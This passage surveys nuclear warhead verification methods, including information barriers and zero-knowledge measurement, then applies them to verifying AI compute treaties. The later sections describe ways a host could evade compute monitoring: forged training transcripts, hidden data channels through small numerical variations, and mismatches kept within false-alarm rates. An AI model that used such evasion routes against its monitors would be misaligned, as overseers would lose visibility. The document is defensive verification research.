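Britain and Norway have worked together on an information barrier since 2007. Norway has no nuclear weapons, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids Britain to help it acquire them, so the partners could not use weapons information in the design. Hoibraten (2011) calls their work the first collaboration on verifying warhead dismantlement between a state with nuclear weapons and one without. By 2010 the partners had tackled only parts of the analysis and used other materials in place of plutonium.

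The later version is light, runs on batteries and uses standard electronic parts. It checks that plutonium is present and that the share of plutonium-239 is high enough, but it does not check the mass. In 2012 the partners tested it at Dounreay in Scotland on samples of several hundred grams, then changed the analysis to make it more accurate. In 2014 they tested it again on internationally recognised plutonium standards. *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015) reports that the barrier could confirm weapons-grade plutonium in a laboratory. The partners still had to work out how to interpret a result from an unknown item in a working weapons facility.

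During a practice inspection at Britain's Atomic Weapons Establishment in December 2010, secrecy about the detector's surroundings weakened confidence in the measurement. British staff, playing the host, would not describe how the warhead containers were made. The Norwegian inspectors also knew too little about the building where they would use the detector, so they could not rule out ways of making it give a false result. Even a perfect information barrier would not have solved this problem.

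Another advantage of joint design is that outsiders can check the method if the partners publish it. Britain and Norway published their algorithm in detail, and *Investigating the method of UK - Norway initiative Information Barrier* (Reistad, Syed and colleagues, 2019) uses it to study how sensitive and robust the calculations are.

Sandia has since tried dividing the device between the two sides. *Authenticating Treaty Processor Systems* (Brotz, Hymel and colleagues, 2016) points out that the processor is the part most likely to be too complex to check. Sandia's reprogrammable barrier therefore uses a chip whose circuits engineers can configure for a particular task, and which omits many of the functions of an ordinary microprocessor. The same hardware could work with different sensors, so the parties would not have to certify and authenticate a new machine for each one (Brotz, Polack and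 colleagues, *Development of a General, Modular, Reprogrammable Information Barrier for Arms Control*).

*Improving Trust in Information Barriers through Separate Provisioning of Hardware and Firmware* (Brotz, Polack and colleagues, 2024) describes a version in which the host supplies the hardware for the secret side and the inspector supplies the program that runs on it. Each also supplies its own open side to receive the result. Because the host controls the physical ways out of the secret side, a program written to leak data would have difficulty sending it out. The inspector controls the calculation, so a dishonest host would have to falsify the answer through hardware alone. The host would still need to examine the program for subtler leaks, such as an answer that depends on a secret the program was not supposed to test.

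### No use under a treaty

No arms control treaty has used an electronic information barrier to inspect a warhead. The Trilateral Initiative ended in 2002, seven years before the machine it had specified was ready to demonstrate. In 2018 Glaser wrote that almost thirty years of research had produced several prototypes but no viable and widely accepted system. Some researchers, including Glaser, have therefore turned to zero-knowledge methods, which avoid electronics in the critical parts of the measurement.

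Technical doubts are only part of the explanation. Sandia built TRADS for START III, a proposed treaty that the United States and Russia never concluded, and no later agreement has required inspectors to confirm that a warhead is real. Now that New START has ended, the two countries have no binding inspections of their strategic forces in which to try an information barrier.

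## Zero-knowledge measurement of nuclear warheads

In 2012 Alexander Glaser and Robert Goldston of Princeton and Boaz Barak of Microsoft proposed a way to compare warheads that, unlike an information barrier, would never record their secrets. They adapted the *zero-knowledge proof*, a procedure from cryptography that convinces the checker that a statement is true and reveals nothing else.

The Institute of Nuclear Materials Management's *Information Analysis Technologies, Techniques and Methods for Safeguards, Nonproliferation and Arms Control* (2014) gives an example with marbles. Alice has two cups that hold the same number of marbles, and she wants to prove this to Bob without revealing the number. If each cup holds 37, she secretly puts 63 marbles in each of two buckets and lets Bob decide which cup to empty into which bucket. He then counts 100 marbles in each bucket. An honest Alice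 would always produce this result, so Bob learns nothing from it about how many marbles were in each cup.

If the cups held 37 and 30, Alice could prepare buckets of 63 and 70 and hope that Bob paired them so that each total came to 100. Half the time he would pair them the other way and count 93 and 107. After five rounds, with fresh buckets each time, she would have only a 3 per cent chance of escaping detection.

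### Topping up to 1,000

The three scientists published the warhead version in *Nature* as *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (2014). Glaser, Barak and Goldston, in *Toward a Secure Inspection System for Nuclear Warhead Verification Without Information Barrier*, describe the procedure in more detail. A beam of fast neutrons passes through a sealed container and strikes an array of detectors behind it. Dense parts of the warhead block more neutrons than light parts, so the raw counts would form an image of the inside. To prevent this, the host secretly exposes each detector to neutrons beforehand. This *preload* equals the number of neutrons that a genuine warhead would block at that position:

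preload + signal from a genuine warhead = *N*max

Both sides know *N*max, the count a detector would record with nothing in the beam. If the item is genuine, every detector's final count is about *N*max, so the image is blank.

Suppose *N*max is 1,000, and a genuine warhead lets 400 neutrons through to a particular detector. The host preloads 600 counts, so the total is 1,000. A fake that lets through only 300 gives a total of 900. The standard deviation of a count of random events is the square root of the expected count, here about 31.6, so the fake's total is about 3.2 standard deviations below the expected 1,000.

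A genuine item would give a reading that low in about one detector in 1,300. The array that Glaser and colleagues simulated had 367 detectors, so about a quarter of honest inspections would include at least one. Inspectors therefore have to judge all the counts together. The simulated item was a British test object made of concentric shells, including 7.75 kilograms of tungsten, and the fake had lead in place of the tungsten. With the best statistical test, 60 to 65 detectors were enough to detect the fake more than 99 per cent of the time. The same test wrongly rejected 5 per cent of genuine items, which inspectors would then measure again.

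Smaller changes are much harder to detect. When lead replaced only 7 per cent of the tungsten in the fake, a 95 per cent chance of detection might have required 32,000 counts per detector, according to the Institute of Nuclear Materials Management paper.

The random noise must not carry information either. If the host preloaded exactly 600 counts into a detector every time, all the variation would come from the 400 neutrons that had passed through the warhead. The totals would then have a standard deviation of 20, the square root of 400. An inspector who saw enough totals could measure this standard deviation and square it to get 400. The preload therefore has to vary randomly too, around an average of 600. The standard deviation of the total is then √(600 + 400), or √1,000, whatever the warhead's design.

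The inspector's choice has the same purpose as Bob's. For each position, the host offers a pair of preloaded detectors, and the inspector decides which to use on the item under test and which on a reference warhead. A host that knew its fake would add 300 could preload 700 for it to reach the expected 1,000. But if the inspector swapped the detectors, the fake would give 900 and the reference 1,100. If the host instead preloaded 650 in both, the totals would be 950 and 1,050. Each is only 1.6 standard deviations from 1,000, which is easy to miss in one detector but not across dozens.

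Testing many warheads together improves the inspector's odds of catching a fake without many repeated tests. Philippe, Barak and Glaser (2015), in *Designing Protocols for Nuclear Warhead Verification*, consider 25 warheads and one reference, with 26 sets of preloads that the inspector assigns at random. A host that presents one fake escapes only if the fake gets the set made for it, so the host has a 96 per cent chance of being caught. Presenting 25 fakes gives the same odds, because only the reference has to get the right set. With 13 fakes, the host's chance of escaping falls to about one in ten million. A cheating host therefore has the best chance of escaping if it fakes either one warhead or all 25.

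### Bubbles instead of electronics

*A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol*, the original 2012 proposal by Glaser, Barak and Goldston, described two detectors that would start at the same random number and wrap around as they counted, like a clock. Each final reading would look random, and only the difference between the two would carry information. That design depended on a hypothetical detector. By 2013, the three researchers had switched to a fixed total and to *bubble detectors*, which already existed.

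A bubble detector is a glass tube of gel containing tiny droplets of liquid heated past its boiling point. When a fast neutron strikes a droplet, the droplet can turn into a visible bubble. The bubbles remain, so their number reflects the tube's total exposure, and nobody can tell a preloaded bubble from a later one. The detector has no chip that could hide a switch or a memory. After the inspection, the inspector can compress the bubbles back into droplets and test whether the tube works.

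Philippe, Goldston and colleagues (2016), in *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification*, tried the method at Princeton with two-inch cubes of aluminium and steel under a metal hood. They used seven detectors and one beam direction, and added up ten exposures to reach an *N*max of 1,191. They compared an identical arrangement and four fakes with the reference:

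| Object under the hood | Chance that an identical object would differ this much |
|---|---|
| Same arrangement as the reference | 47 per cent |
| Left and right swapped | Less than 1 in 10¹⁶ |
| One steel cube added | Less than 1 in 10¹⁶ |
| One steel cube removed | About 3 in 10¹⁶ |
| One steel cube replaced with aluminium | 1.3 per cent |

Catching the last fake depends on the agreed threshold. Rejecting any result below 5 per cent would have caught it, but rejecting only those below 1 per cent would not. More counts would make such a fake easier to detect. Overlooked mismatches also make random assignment less likely to expose a cheating host. Philippe and colleagues calculate that with ten items and a 10 per cent chance of missing a mismatch, a cheating host would escape 19 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent if no mismatch were missed.

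The noise in this experiment still depended on the reference object, because the team had calculated the preloads from only ten images of it. A host could reduce this leak by taking more images before the inspection.

Fast neutrons also pass through different isotopes of the same element in much the same way, so a host might replace weapons-grade plutonium with reactor-grade plutonium of the same shape and hardly change the image. To detect such a swap, the Princeton group proposes using neutrons of several energies and placing extra detectors at the side. With the beam off, these detectors would count the neutrons that the plutonium emits on its own, and reactor-grade plutonium emits many more.

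### The physical hash

A nucleus can absorb and re-emit X-rays or gamma rays of certain energies, which differ for each isotope. In *Physical cryptographic verification of nuclear warheads* (2016), Kemp, Danagoulian and colleagues at MIT proposed using this effect to compare warheads.

A beam of high-energy X-rays passes through the warhead, whose isotopes absorb some of the rays at energies specific to each isotope. The remaining rays strike a foil that contains the same isotopes in amounts known only to the host. The foil emits rays at those energies, and detectors shielded from the warhead record their spectrum, called the *physical hash*. The inspector can keep this hash and compare it with that of a reference warhead, measured with the same foil.

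A hash conceals the warhead because many combinations of warhead and foil give the same result. Suppose the detectors count 300 rays at one energy. The foil might produce 600 with nothing in front of it and the warhead let half of them through, or the foil might produce 1,000 and the warhead let 30 per cent through. Without knowing the foil, the inspector can't tell which.

The comparison with a digital hash is loose, because a slightly different warhead gives only a slightly different spectrum. This is useful, because two genuine warheads are never exactly alike, but it also means the spectrum still contains some information about the object.

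The inspector also measures the warheads from random directions, because a fake that matched a real warhead from one direction would probably not match it from another. *Researchers develop a 'physical cryptography' for secure and accurate accounting* (Murphy, 2016) reports that in simulations of a Soviet warhead, a pair of 21-second measurements detected a set of standard fakes more than 99.9 per cent of the time. Kemp said it would be easier to build a new weapon than a fake that could pass the test.

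*Experimental demonstration of an isotope-sensitive warhead verification technique using nuclear resonance fluorescence* (Vavrek, Henderson and Danagoulian, 2017) tested the idea on a stand-in for a warhead, made of a few millimetres of depleted uranium between plastic sheets, and on fakes with lead in place of some or all of the uranium. Each measurement took about an hour. The three fakes with no uranium differed from the reference by 7.9 to 10.7 standard deviations, and one that kept half its uranium differed by 4.6. A second measurement of the genuine object differed by 1.7, mainly because the beam had changed overnight. An alarm threshold of 3 standard deviations would have given the right result for all five, but a threshold of 5 would have passed the fake with half its uranium.

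Vavrek and colleagues do not call this method zero-knowledge, because the inspector sees the whole spectrum. Each isotope produces several peaks, which an inspector might be able to combine to calculate the warhead's thickness. They suggest that the host also put plates of warhead material, of secret thickness, in the beam. The inspector could then calculate only the total thickness of the warhead and plates. The experiment omitted these plates because they would have weakened the beam.

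### A version with slow neutrons

*Nuclear disarmament verification via resonant phenomena* (Hecla and Danagoulian, 2018) simulated a related method that uses slow neutrons, which isotopes also absorb at particular energies. The paper describes the method as amounting to a physical zero-knowledge proof. *A physically cryptographic warhead verification system using neutron induced nuclear resonances* (Engel and Danagoulian, 2019) then tested a simpler version, which it does not claim is a zero-knowledge proof. In this version, a secret filter of weapon materials conceals the object's contribution, and a single detector measures the energies of the neutrons that pass through both the object and the filter.

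Molybdenum and tungsten stood in for two isotopes of plutonium. In measurements of about five minutes each, the system rejected cylinders with the wrong proportions of the two metals. It accepted a box in place of a cylinder when the beam passed straight through, but rejected the box when it was turned 45 or 90 degrees. It accepted identical cylinders at all three angles. The host has to provide a new filter for each angle, because otherwise an inspector could compare the measurements and learn about the object's shape.

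Turning the object would not expose every fake. Two hollow spheres with walls of the same thickness but different diameters can look the same from every angle if they turn about their centres, and the core of a warhead may well be a hollow sphere. Engel and Danagoulian suggest moving the object sideways as well, or turning it about a random point.

The method also works only on the bare core, because the explosive around it would stop nearly all the slow neutrons. The host would have to take the warhead apart first, in a controlled space where nobody could swap the parts. Taking it apart could expose secrets before the measurement began. After American dismantlement trials in the 1960s, a 1969 report concluded that demonstrating the destruction of weapons in existing facilities would reveal many classified details, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Seeking Verifiable Destruction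 of Nuclear Warheads*.

### Sandia's rotating mask

A preloaded detector contains a negative image of a warhead, so the host cannot let the inspector examine it before the measurement. Marleau and Krentz-Wee, in *Investigation into Practical Implementations of a Zero Knowledge Protocol*, identify this as a problem with all physical designs proposed until then. In the Princeton method, the inspector's random choice and later tests of the tubes partly compensate for it.

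Peter Marleau's group at Sandia built CONFIDANTE, a device that needs no preload. Sandia described it in R&D World's *Overcoming the Trust Barrier in Nuclear Weapons Verification Measurements* (2017). Two objects stand on opposite sides of a single neutron detector, and a cylinder with a pattern of openings turns around the detector. The pattern on one half of the cylinder is the reverse of the other, so whenever an opening lets in neutrons from one object, the matching part of the other half blocks neutrons from the other object. As the cylinder turns, the count rate stays constant if the objects are identical and varies if they differ.

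Since the detector holds nothing secret, the inspector can watch the count rate live and might even run the measurement. But the two objects have to be lined up very precisely, and Marleau said that a slight misalignment could reveal outlines. The device could limit this by reducing the data to a single measure of how steady the rate was. The host and the inspector would then have to trust a calculation again, though a much simpler one than the one used in a plutonium measurement.

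Vavrek and colleagues also point out that CONFIDANTE detects neutrons that the objects themselves give off, and that as of 2017 nobody had shown it could reject a different neutron source of similar shape and strength.

### When a match fails

A zero-knowledge proof protects a host only if the host follows the procedure correctly. In September 2014 specialists from Sandia and Los Alamos examined the Princeton method. Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues concluded in *Report on a Zero-Knowledge Protocol Tabletop Exercise* (2015) that any failed match reveals some of the preload. In the worst case, the neutron source never switches on and the detectors contain only the preload. An inspector could then subtract each count from *N*max to get a complete image of the warhead.

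A host that cheats also risks revealing its secrets, which the Princeton group considers a further deterrent. But an honest host could also reveal its secrets if a container is misplaced or detectors are mixed up.

Even errors too small to cause a failed match can gradually reveal the secret image if measurements are repeated. If the neutron source is always 2 per cent too weak, a detector that should receive 400 neutrons through the warhead gets 392, and its total is 992 instead of 1,000. Another that should receive 800 gets 784, and its total is 984. In one measurement, random variation of about 32 hides both shortfalls. After 400 measurements of the same type of warhead, the averages would be uncertain by only about 1.6 counts, and the inspector could see that the second shortfall was about twice the first, and therefore that about twice as many neutrons had passed through the warhead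 to the second detector.

Both groups suggest shuffling the detectors before anyone counts the bubbles. The inspector would still see that some totals were wrong, but not which part of the warhead they came from. Marleau and colleagues caution that the spread of the counts alone might reveal something. A separate monitor on the neutron source would also help by showing when the dose was wrong.

The host could also look at the results first and withhold any that an accident had spoiled. This is risky for the inspector, because a host whose fake had received the wrong preload could claim an accident. The Princeton group's later proposal has the host *commit* to a result before releasing it, which would stop the host from altering it but not from refusing to show it. The parties would probably have to limit the number of results a host could withhold, or treat a refusal as a failure.

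Inspectors would also want to see the equipment reject a fake, since a system that always gave a blank image would be worthless. Testing a fake with a preload made for a real warhead would reveal secrets. The parties could use unclassified objects instead, as the Princeton team did with its cubes, but the inspectors would then have to trust that the equipment worked the same way on a warhead.

An information barrier handles a mismatch better than preloaded detectors do, because it shows only a red light. Philippe, Barak and Glaser note that a barrier both sides could trust would be a kind of zero-knowledge proof. Preloaded detectors are much simpler to check than a barrier's electronics, but they require the host to make almost no mistakes.

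### Finding one real warhead

All these methods show only that two objects are alike, so the inspector needs a reference that is known to be real, as with templates. Princeton researchers sometimes call it the "golden warhead", according to Princeton University's *PPPL and Princeton scientists developing novel system for verifying nuclear warheads* (2013).

The usual proposal is to take the reference warhead from a deployed missile, because a dummy there would weaken the host's defences. Engel and Danagoulian imagine inspectors arriving at a missile base unannounced and choosing a warhead at random, which the two sides would then take to the dismantlement site together, under seals that show tampering. The measurement would protect the warhead's design, but the host would have to let foreigners choose a working weapon and follow it across the country. START inspectors visited missile bases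 but did not take warheads away.

A host might still put a few dummies on missiles, hoping inspectors would choose one. Marleau and colleagues suggest choosing several warheads from different missiles and comparing them with one another. Suppose one deployed warhead in five is a dummy and the inspectors choose five. The chance that all five are dummies is about 1 in 3,000, and the chance that all five are real is 33 per cent. Otherwise the set contains both kinds, and the comparison should expose the difference. This is fairly strong protection, although the inspectors would have to repeat the comparison for each type of warhead.

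The reference must stay genuine for as long as the inspections last. In the Princeton method, it must be present at every comparison, so both sides would have to guard it for years. Inspectors using the MIT method could keep the reference's spectrum instead, but they would have to guard the foil and keep the beam steady. With CONFIDANTE, a warhead that had matched the reference could serve as the next reference if it never left joint custody.

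### Tests on nuclear material

Of these experiments, Sandia's came closest to using weapons material. At the Livermore laboratory, CONFIDANTE gave a steady count for two identical hemispheres of plutonium dioxide and an unsteady one for two different objects. However, warhead cores contain metal rather than oxide, and the staff knew beforehand which objects were identical. In 2017 Marleau hoped to hold another test at the Pantex warhead plant.

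The MIT experiment used depleted uranium, which cannot sustain the chain reaction of a bomb. Uranium-235 and plutonium-239 give weaker signals, and real warheads are much thicker than the stand-ins, so Vavrek and colleagues estimate that their equipment would need several orders of magnitude more time to measure a realistic warhead. A dedicated facility with a beam about 200 times stronger and 30 detectors instead of three might take 15 to 20 minutes per direction for one uranium design and about five hours for the hardest plutonium design. They put the cost at around $5 million, which is small for a disarmament treaty. They think weapons laboratories will have to assess the method, because universities cannot work with classified designs.

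Some later work addresses whether the sensors themselves can be trusted. Philippe and d'Errico (2020), in *A physical unclonable neutron sensor for nuclear arms control inspections*, demonstrated a passive sensor meant to produce trustworthy data without trusted electronics. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025) proposes a system for exchanging encrypted data about warheads and tracking them, and describes the physical zero-knowledge methods as often dependent on specialised hardware and limited, one-time measurements. Tracking could help with the golden warhead problem, because a record the host had committed to years earlier would be hard to rewrite to match a fake. Inspectors would still need a physical measurement to show that the object in the container was the one in the record.

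## Confirming how AI chips are used without seeing the work

An inspector standing beside a rack of AI chips can't tell whether they are answering customers' questions or training a secret model. To find out, the inspector would have to examine the data that pass through the chips, and those data may include the model itself.

Suppose a treaty bans undeclared training runs of more than 10²⁶ FLOP. The United States once required reports on models trained with more than that (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, 2026). The H100, a leading Nvidia chip of 2022, can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second, so 100,000 of them at full speed would reach the limit in less than 12 days. A treaty could instead limit operations per second, as *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) points out, and either way it has to name the types of chip it covers.

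Inspectors have to establish which chips the host has, what those chips did, and whether any are missing from the host's list. A list of chips and their locations shows how much computing power a country has and where an enemy could attack it. Records of what the chips did can contain model weights, training data, code and customers' private messages. The search for unlisted chips may lead inspectors to chip factories, and to military or intelligence buildings that have nothing to do with the treaty.

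### Snapshots inside the chip

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposed a scheme that many later designs build on. Chinchilla was a 2022 language model. A large model does not fit on one chip, so during training each chip holds a share of the weights and updates it at every step. At random moments, perhaps once every ten days on average, the chip's built-in software would interrupt the work, copy that share of the weights and hash it. The host keeps the copy, and the inspector later collects only the hash. Because the moments are random, the host cannot swap in harmless weights just beforehand.

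A hash of a model's weights does not show how the host produced them, so the host also keeps a *training transcript*, which contains the settings, the training data in order, and copies of the whole model saved at intervals. The host gives the inspector hashes of the transcript, and later loads the transcript itself into a small cluster of computers that both sides trust and that has no outside connection.

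This sealed cluster first checks the transcript against the hashes, then reruns a few short stretches of the training. If it starts from the weights saved at step 1,000 and uses the recorded data for the next 100 steps, the result should closely match the weights saved at step 1,100, apart from small rounding differences. Once the transcript has passed, a program in the cluster can add up the compute and compare it with the limit. The inspector learns the result without seeing the model or the data.

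Inspectors also need a register that tracks chips from the factory onward. In 2023 fewer than two dozen plants worldwide could make such chips. Inspectors would pick chips from the register at random, check their serial numbers, collect the hashes and look for signs of tampering. A host that did not want foreigners in its data centre could send the chips to a neutral site.

Shavit also calculated how many chips inspectors would need to examine. Suppose they want a 90 per cent chance of catching a run of about 10²⁵ FLOP within a month of its end. The run would occupy about 3,800 H100s for 30 days. If the host owns 100,000 of these chips, 3.8 per cent of them took part, and each of those has a 95 per cent chance of having recorded at least one snapshot in that time. A randomly chosen chip therefore has about a 3.6 per cent chance of holding evidence, and the inspectors need to examine about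 63 chips a month.

For a world with ten million chips, each three times as fast, Shavit calculated that 232,000 chips would have to be inspected each year. If each inspector checked 1,000 chips a year, this would require 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 the IAEA had in 2021. The calculation applies only to runs of at least twice the limit, because a snapshot from before a run crossed the limit cannot show a violation.

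Shavit acknowledged that companies had already bought hundreds of thousands of chips, many without the necessary security features. Shavit also acknowledged that the built-in software could not reliably distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate modelling, so some chips would have to be exempt.

No one had a proven method of detecting a forged transcript either, especially from a state willing to use more computing power on the forgery than on the training. The host could commit to its data and settings before training starts, when it cannot yet know which weights the snapshots will record. But this is difficult when a model learns from its own attempts, as AI companies now often train models to do, because the data do not exist in advance.

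### Devices outside the chip

If one state's companies design the chips, the other state also has to trust that the software logging the snapshots has no back door. Most later proposals therefore rely more on separate, simpler devices.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes the general method as *compute accounting*. The host keeps a register of what its chips did, proves that the register is accurate, and shows that the unexplained chip-hours are too few for a violation. For example, 100,000 H100s have 72 million chip-hours in a 30-day month, and a run of 10²⁶ FLOP needs about 28 million. If the host can account for 71 million, the remaining 1 million are far too few for such a run. But at 1 million a month, unexplained chip-hours would add up to enough for one in a little over two years.

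Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification. One uses security features inside the chips. Two use outside devices, namely *network taps*, which copy the data passing through a cable, and sensors that measure things such as power. The other three are whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. A complete version of each layer is meant to be able to verify compliance alone, so that no single failure ruins the system. That seems optimistic for the three layers that rely on people, whose effectiveness Baker and colleagues call unclear.

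*Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, focuses on two ways to produce the commitments. One uses trusted execution environments in existing chips, and the other uses new network devices that hash all the traffic. In both cases, the host later submits the real data to a sealed, neutral data centre that both states build, maintain and guard.

Harack and colleagues think the network devices could be much easier to check than AI chips, because the two states could jointly make them in an older kind of factory. Nobody can fully examine one of the most advanced chips once it is finished without destroying it.

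### One check from start to finish

*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* gives the most detailed account of a check. It is a working draft that its author posted online so that experts could find its mistakes. The design works without a chip that both states trust, and it uses a gateway like the one Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues describe in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026).

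The host's chips sit in a closed group, and every cable to the outside passes through the gateway. The gateway hashes all the traffic, including customers' questions and the model's answers, without interpreting it. It sends the inspector only the hashes, through an optical fibre.

A simple splitter, made by fusing two fibres so that the light divides between them, gives the host an identical copy of what the inspector receives. The host calculates the same hashes from its own records to confirm that nothing else has left. Because a dishonest gateway could otherwise signal through small changes in timing, a device under the host's control re-sends the hashes on a fixed schedule. A second splitter lets the inspector check that the host did not alter the hashes.

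The gateway also overwrites parts of the network traffic where the host could hide a message to the outside. When one of these parts has to contain a random number, each side commits to a number before either reveals its own, and the gateway combines the two. The warhead device TRIS created its private key in much the same way.

The host stores the traffic in readable form. Later, the inspector picks hashes at random and sends its choice over a one-way link to a sealed cluster in the host's data centre. The host must supply the data behind each hash, along with the model and the technical details needed to repeat the computation.

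The sealed cluster contains at least three separate computer systems. The host trusts one, the inspector trusts another, and a third party supplies the third. Each hashes the data again to confirm that they match the originals, then reruns the computation to check whether the declared model gives the recorded answer.

The AI chips that do this heavy work may not be trustworthy either. A small, simple computer therefore gives them the question without the answer the host recorded, then compares their answer with the recorded one itself. A rigged chip cannot fake a match because it never receives the recorded answer.

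Nothing leaves the cluster unless the systems agree. If the piece passes, the inspector receives confirmation for that hash. If it fails, the inspector learns which hash failed but does not see the data. If the systems disagree, an investigation follows. A dishonest system could disagree on purpose to signal one bit of information each time, so the two sides have to agree in advance how many disagreements they will tolerate.

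For a training run, the pieces would be stretches of the transcript, as in Shavit's scheme. A gateway at the edge of the data centre is meant to stop the host from getting the results of secret work out. Little of the training traffic passes through it, because the chips exchange most of their data over internal cables. To monitor training as it happens, inspectors would need to tap those cables, which carry far more data than the gateway, or have other evidence of how busy the chips were.

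### How many pieces to check

Suppose 1 per cent of the recorded pieces are false. A random check has a 99 per cent chance of picking a true one, so the chance that 300 checks all miss is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9 per cent. The inspector therefore has about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one false piece. Fewer false pieces require more checks:

| Random checks | Chance of catching one if 1% are false | Chance of catching one if 0.1% are false |
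|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 10% |
| 300 | 95% | 26% |
| 1,000 | Over 99.9% | 63% |
| 3,000 | Almost 100% | 95% |

These chances hardly depend on the total number of pieces. The same 300 checks work for a million pieces or a billion, which makes the method attractive for large data centres.

The treaty, however, limits an amount of compute, not a percentage, so a secret run of fixed size becomes harder to find as the stock of chips grows. If 100,000 H100s ran at full speed for a year, a secret run of 10²⁶ FLOP would be about 3 per cent of their work. If that 3 per cent appeared as false pieces, about 93 checks would give a 95 per cent chance of finding one. With ten million chips, the same run would be only 0.03 per cent of the work, and inspectors would need about 9,500 checks, which is still a small share of the total.

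The calculation assumes that the host commits to every piece before the inspector chooses, and that it cannot predict the choice. Work on chips the inspector doesn't know about never enters the sample. The calculation also assumes that recomputing a false piece always exposes it. If this works only 80 per cent of the time, the chance that 300 checks expose at least one false piece drops only slightly, from 95 to 91 per cent.

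False alarms matter more. If one honest piece in 1,000 fails to match because of a technical fault, 300 checks of an honest host have a 26 per cent chance of producing at least one mismatch. A reader who commented on the low-trust draft argued that a cheating host could keep its mismatches within the normal rate of false alarms until the inspectors learned to ignore them. The draft says that the two sides would need an agreed procedure for tracing a mismatch to an error or to cheating, but does not provide one. This seems the most serious gap in the design, because the Votkinsk dispute showed how long two governments can argue about a single refused scan.

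False alarms depend largely on whether computers can repeat a computation exactly. The draft reports that running a trained model usually gives identical results if the host records details like the software version and how many requests the chips handled together. The same commenter accepted this but expected training to be much harder to repeat, and thought that freezing all the software to keep results repeatable would slow honest work and push it onto unmonitored chips.

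Inspectors have to tolerate small variations in a model's answers, and these variations can also hide data. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that, in the worst case, a site with 200,000 chips could use them to send out about 40 megabits of hidden data a second. At that rate, it could send out a one-terabyte model in under three days. The researchers therefore treat exact recomputation as the main problem still to solve.

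### What carries over from warheads

Most parts of these designs have a counterpart in warhead inspection:

| Checking computation | Checking warheads | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Sealed cluster that reports a match or mismatch | Information barrier with a green or red light | The cluster has to run large programs that change often |
| Separate computer systems that must agree | Identical copies of a device, some for use and some to take apart | Each side can rely on its own machine during the check |
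| Hash of traffic or of a training record | Seal on a container | A hash reveals changes to data but does not prevent copying |
| Recorded power signature of permitted work | Template of a reference warhead | Inspectors need a new signature whenever the work changes |
| Register of chips | Declared list of missiles or warheads | Private companies buy and resell chips in large numbers |

Verifying computing has some advantages over verifying warheads. Warhead measurements are noisy, whereas two copies of a digital record either match or differ. Inspectors can also recheck an old record years later with better software. The sealed cluster does not need a "golden warhead" to check the amount of compute, because it can recompute the work from the record.

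The comparison with warheads fails badly when it comes to copying. A warhead can be in only one place, so inspectors who follow it to the dismantling plant know that one weapon has gone, but a host can copy a model in minutes. Shavit acknowledges that once someone has trained a forbidden model, its weights can spread undetected. If inspectors find a secret training run a month after it ended, they have proved the violation, but the host may still have the model. Shavit suggests setting the alarm at a fraction of the limit, to catch a run before it finishes.

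Copying also makes a leak from the sealed cluster more damaging. The AVNG, the Russian machine for checking plutonium, held data about one object for a few minutes and then erased them. A sealed cluster would hold whole models, and a thief could use a stolen copy at once. The low-trust draft therefore allows practically no leakage from the sealed cluster to the inspector. For the host's own data centre, it aims only to keep hidden channels to the outside below kilobits a second, because a low enough limit can make secret AI work impractical.

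The other important difference is that the cluster's programs are much harder to check. Designers of warhead barriers tried to keep the software short enough for a person to check, and still struggled to satisfy both sides, while recomputing AI work requires complicated chips and large programs. The draft's design deals with this by keeping the comparison simple and letting untrusted machines do the rest. This division is sensible, but it still depends on the three systems not sharing a flaw.

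### Counting chips and reading meters

Simpler methods need no sealed cluster, though each shows less about the training rule:

| Method | What it can show | What it reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Counting chips and installing cameras | Declared chips are present and stay there | The number of chips, their location and the layout of the site |
| Auditing cloud companies' records | How much compute each customer received, if the records are true | Customers and how much compute they buy |
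| Limiting the connections between groups of chips | A group cannot efficiently join a large training run | The network layout, but little about the work |
| Measuring electricity | Roughly how much work chips did, and sometimes what kind | When the site is busy |

Counting chips is the most familiar of these methods. Scher and Thiergart think inspectors could start immediately if states let them into data centres, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as usable now, though it is labour-intensive and cannot be continuous. Inspectors can confirm by counting that the chips are there, but not what they are doing.

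An audit of records comes a little closer to the rule. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) suggests adding up the compute that a cloud company allocated to each customer, based on its usage logs and bills. This is like reading a chemical plant's invoices. It could expose a customer that bought enough compute for a large run, but not a company and a government that falsified the records together.

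Limiting chips' connections reveals less, because it restricts what the chips can do and so reduces the need to watch them. Chips in a large training run have to exchange huge amounts of data, whereas questions and answers in text take up very little. Scher and Thiergart imagine groups of 128 chips with fast connections inside each group and a very slow one to the outside. They think this would need only small changes to existing technology, along with on-site inspectors to make sure nobody adds a cable. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, includes such limits along with monitoring of a site's power, heat and network traffic. The limits would become less useful if developers learned to train large models over slow connections.

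Every operation uses energy, but electricity use is only a rough measure of how much work was done because the energy per operation varies. If an honest host might use 1 to 1.5 units of energy per batch of work, a meter reading of 300 units is consistent with anything from 200 to 300 batches. A dishonest host could therefore do 300 batches and declare only 200.

Kimpson, Baker and Graham used measurements of Nvidia's A100 chip to calculate how much hidden work an inspector with a perfect power meter could fail to rule out. In the worst case it was 116 per cent of the chip's capacity for the declared kind of arithmetic, a figure that can exceed 100 because the chip does other kinds of arithmetic faster. Under a more realistic schedule it was still at least 41 per cent. When the inspector could also recompute the declared work and impose further restrictions, the worst case fell to 5.9 per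 cent. If the same share applied to H100s, 100,000 of them could still do nearly twice the treaty limit in hidden work over a year.

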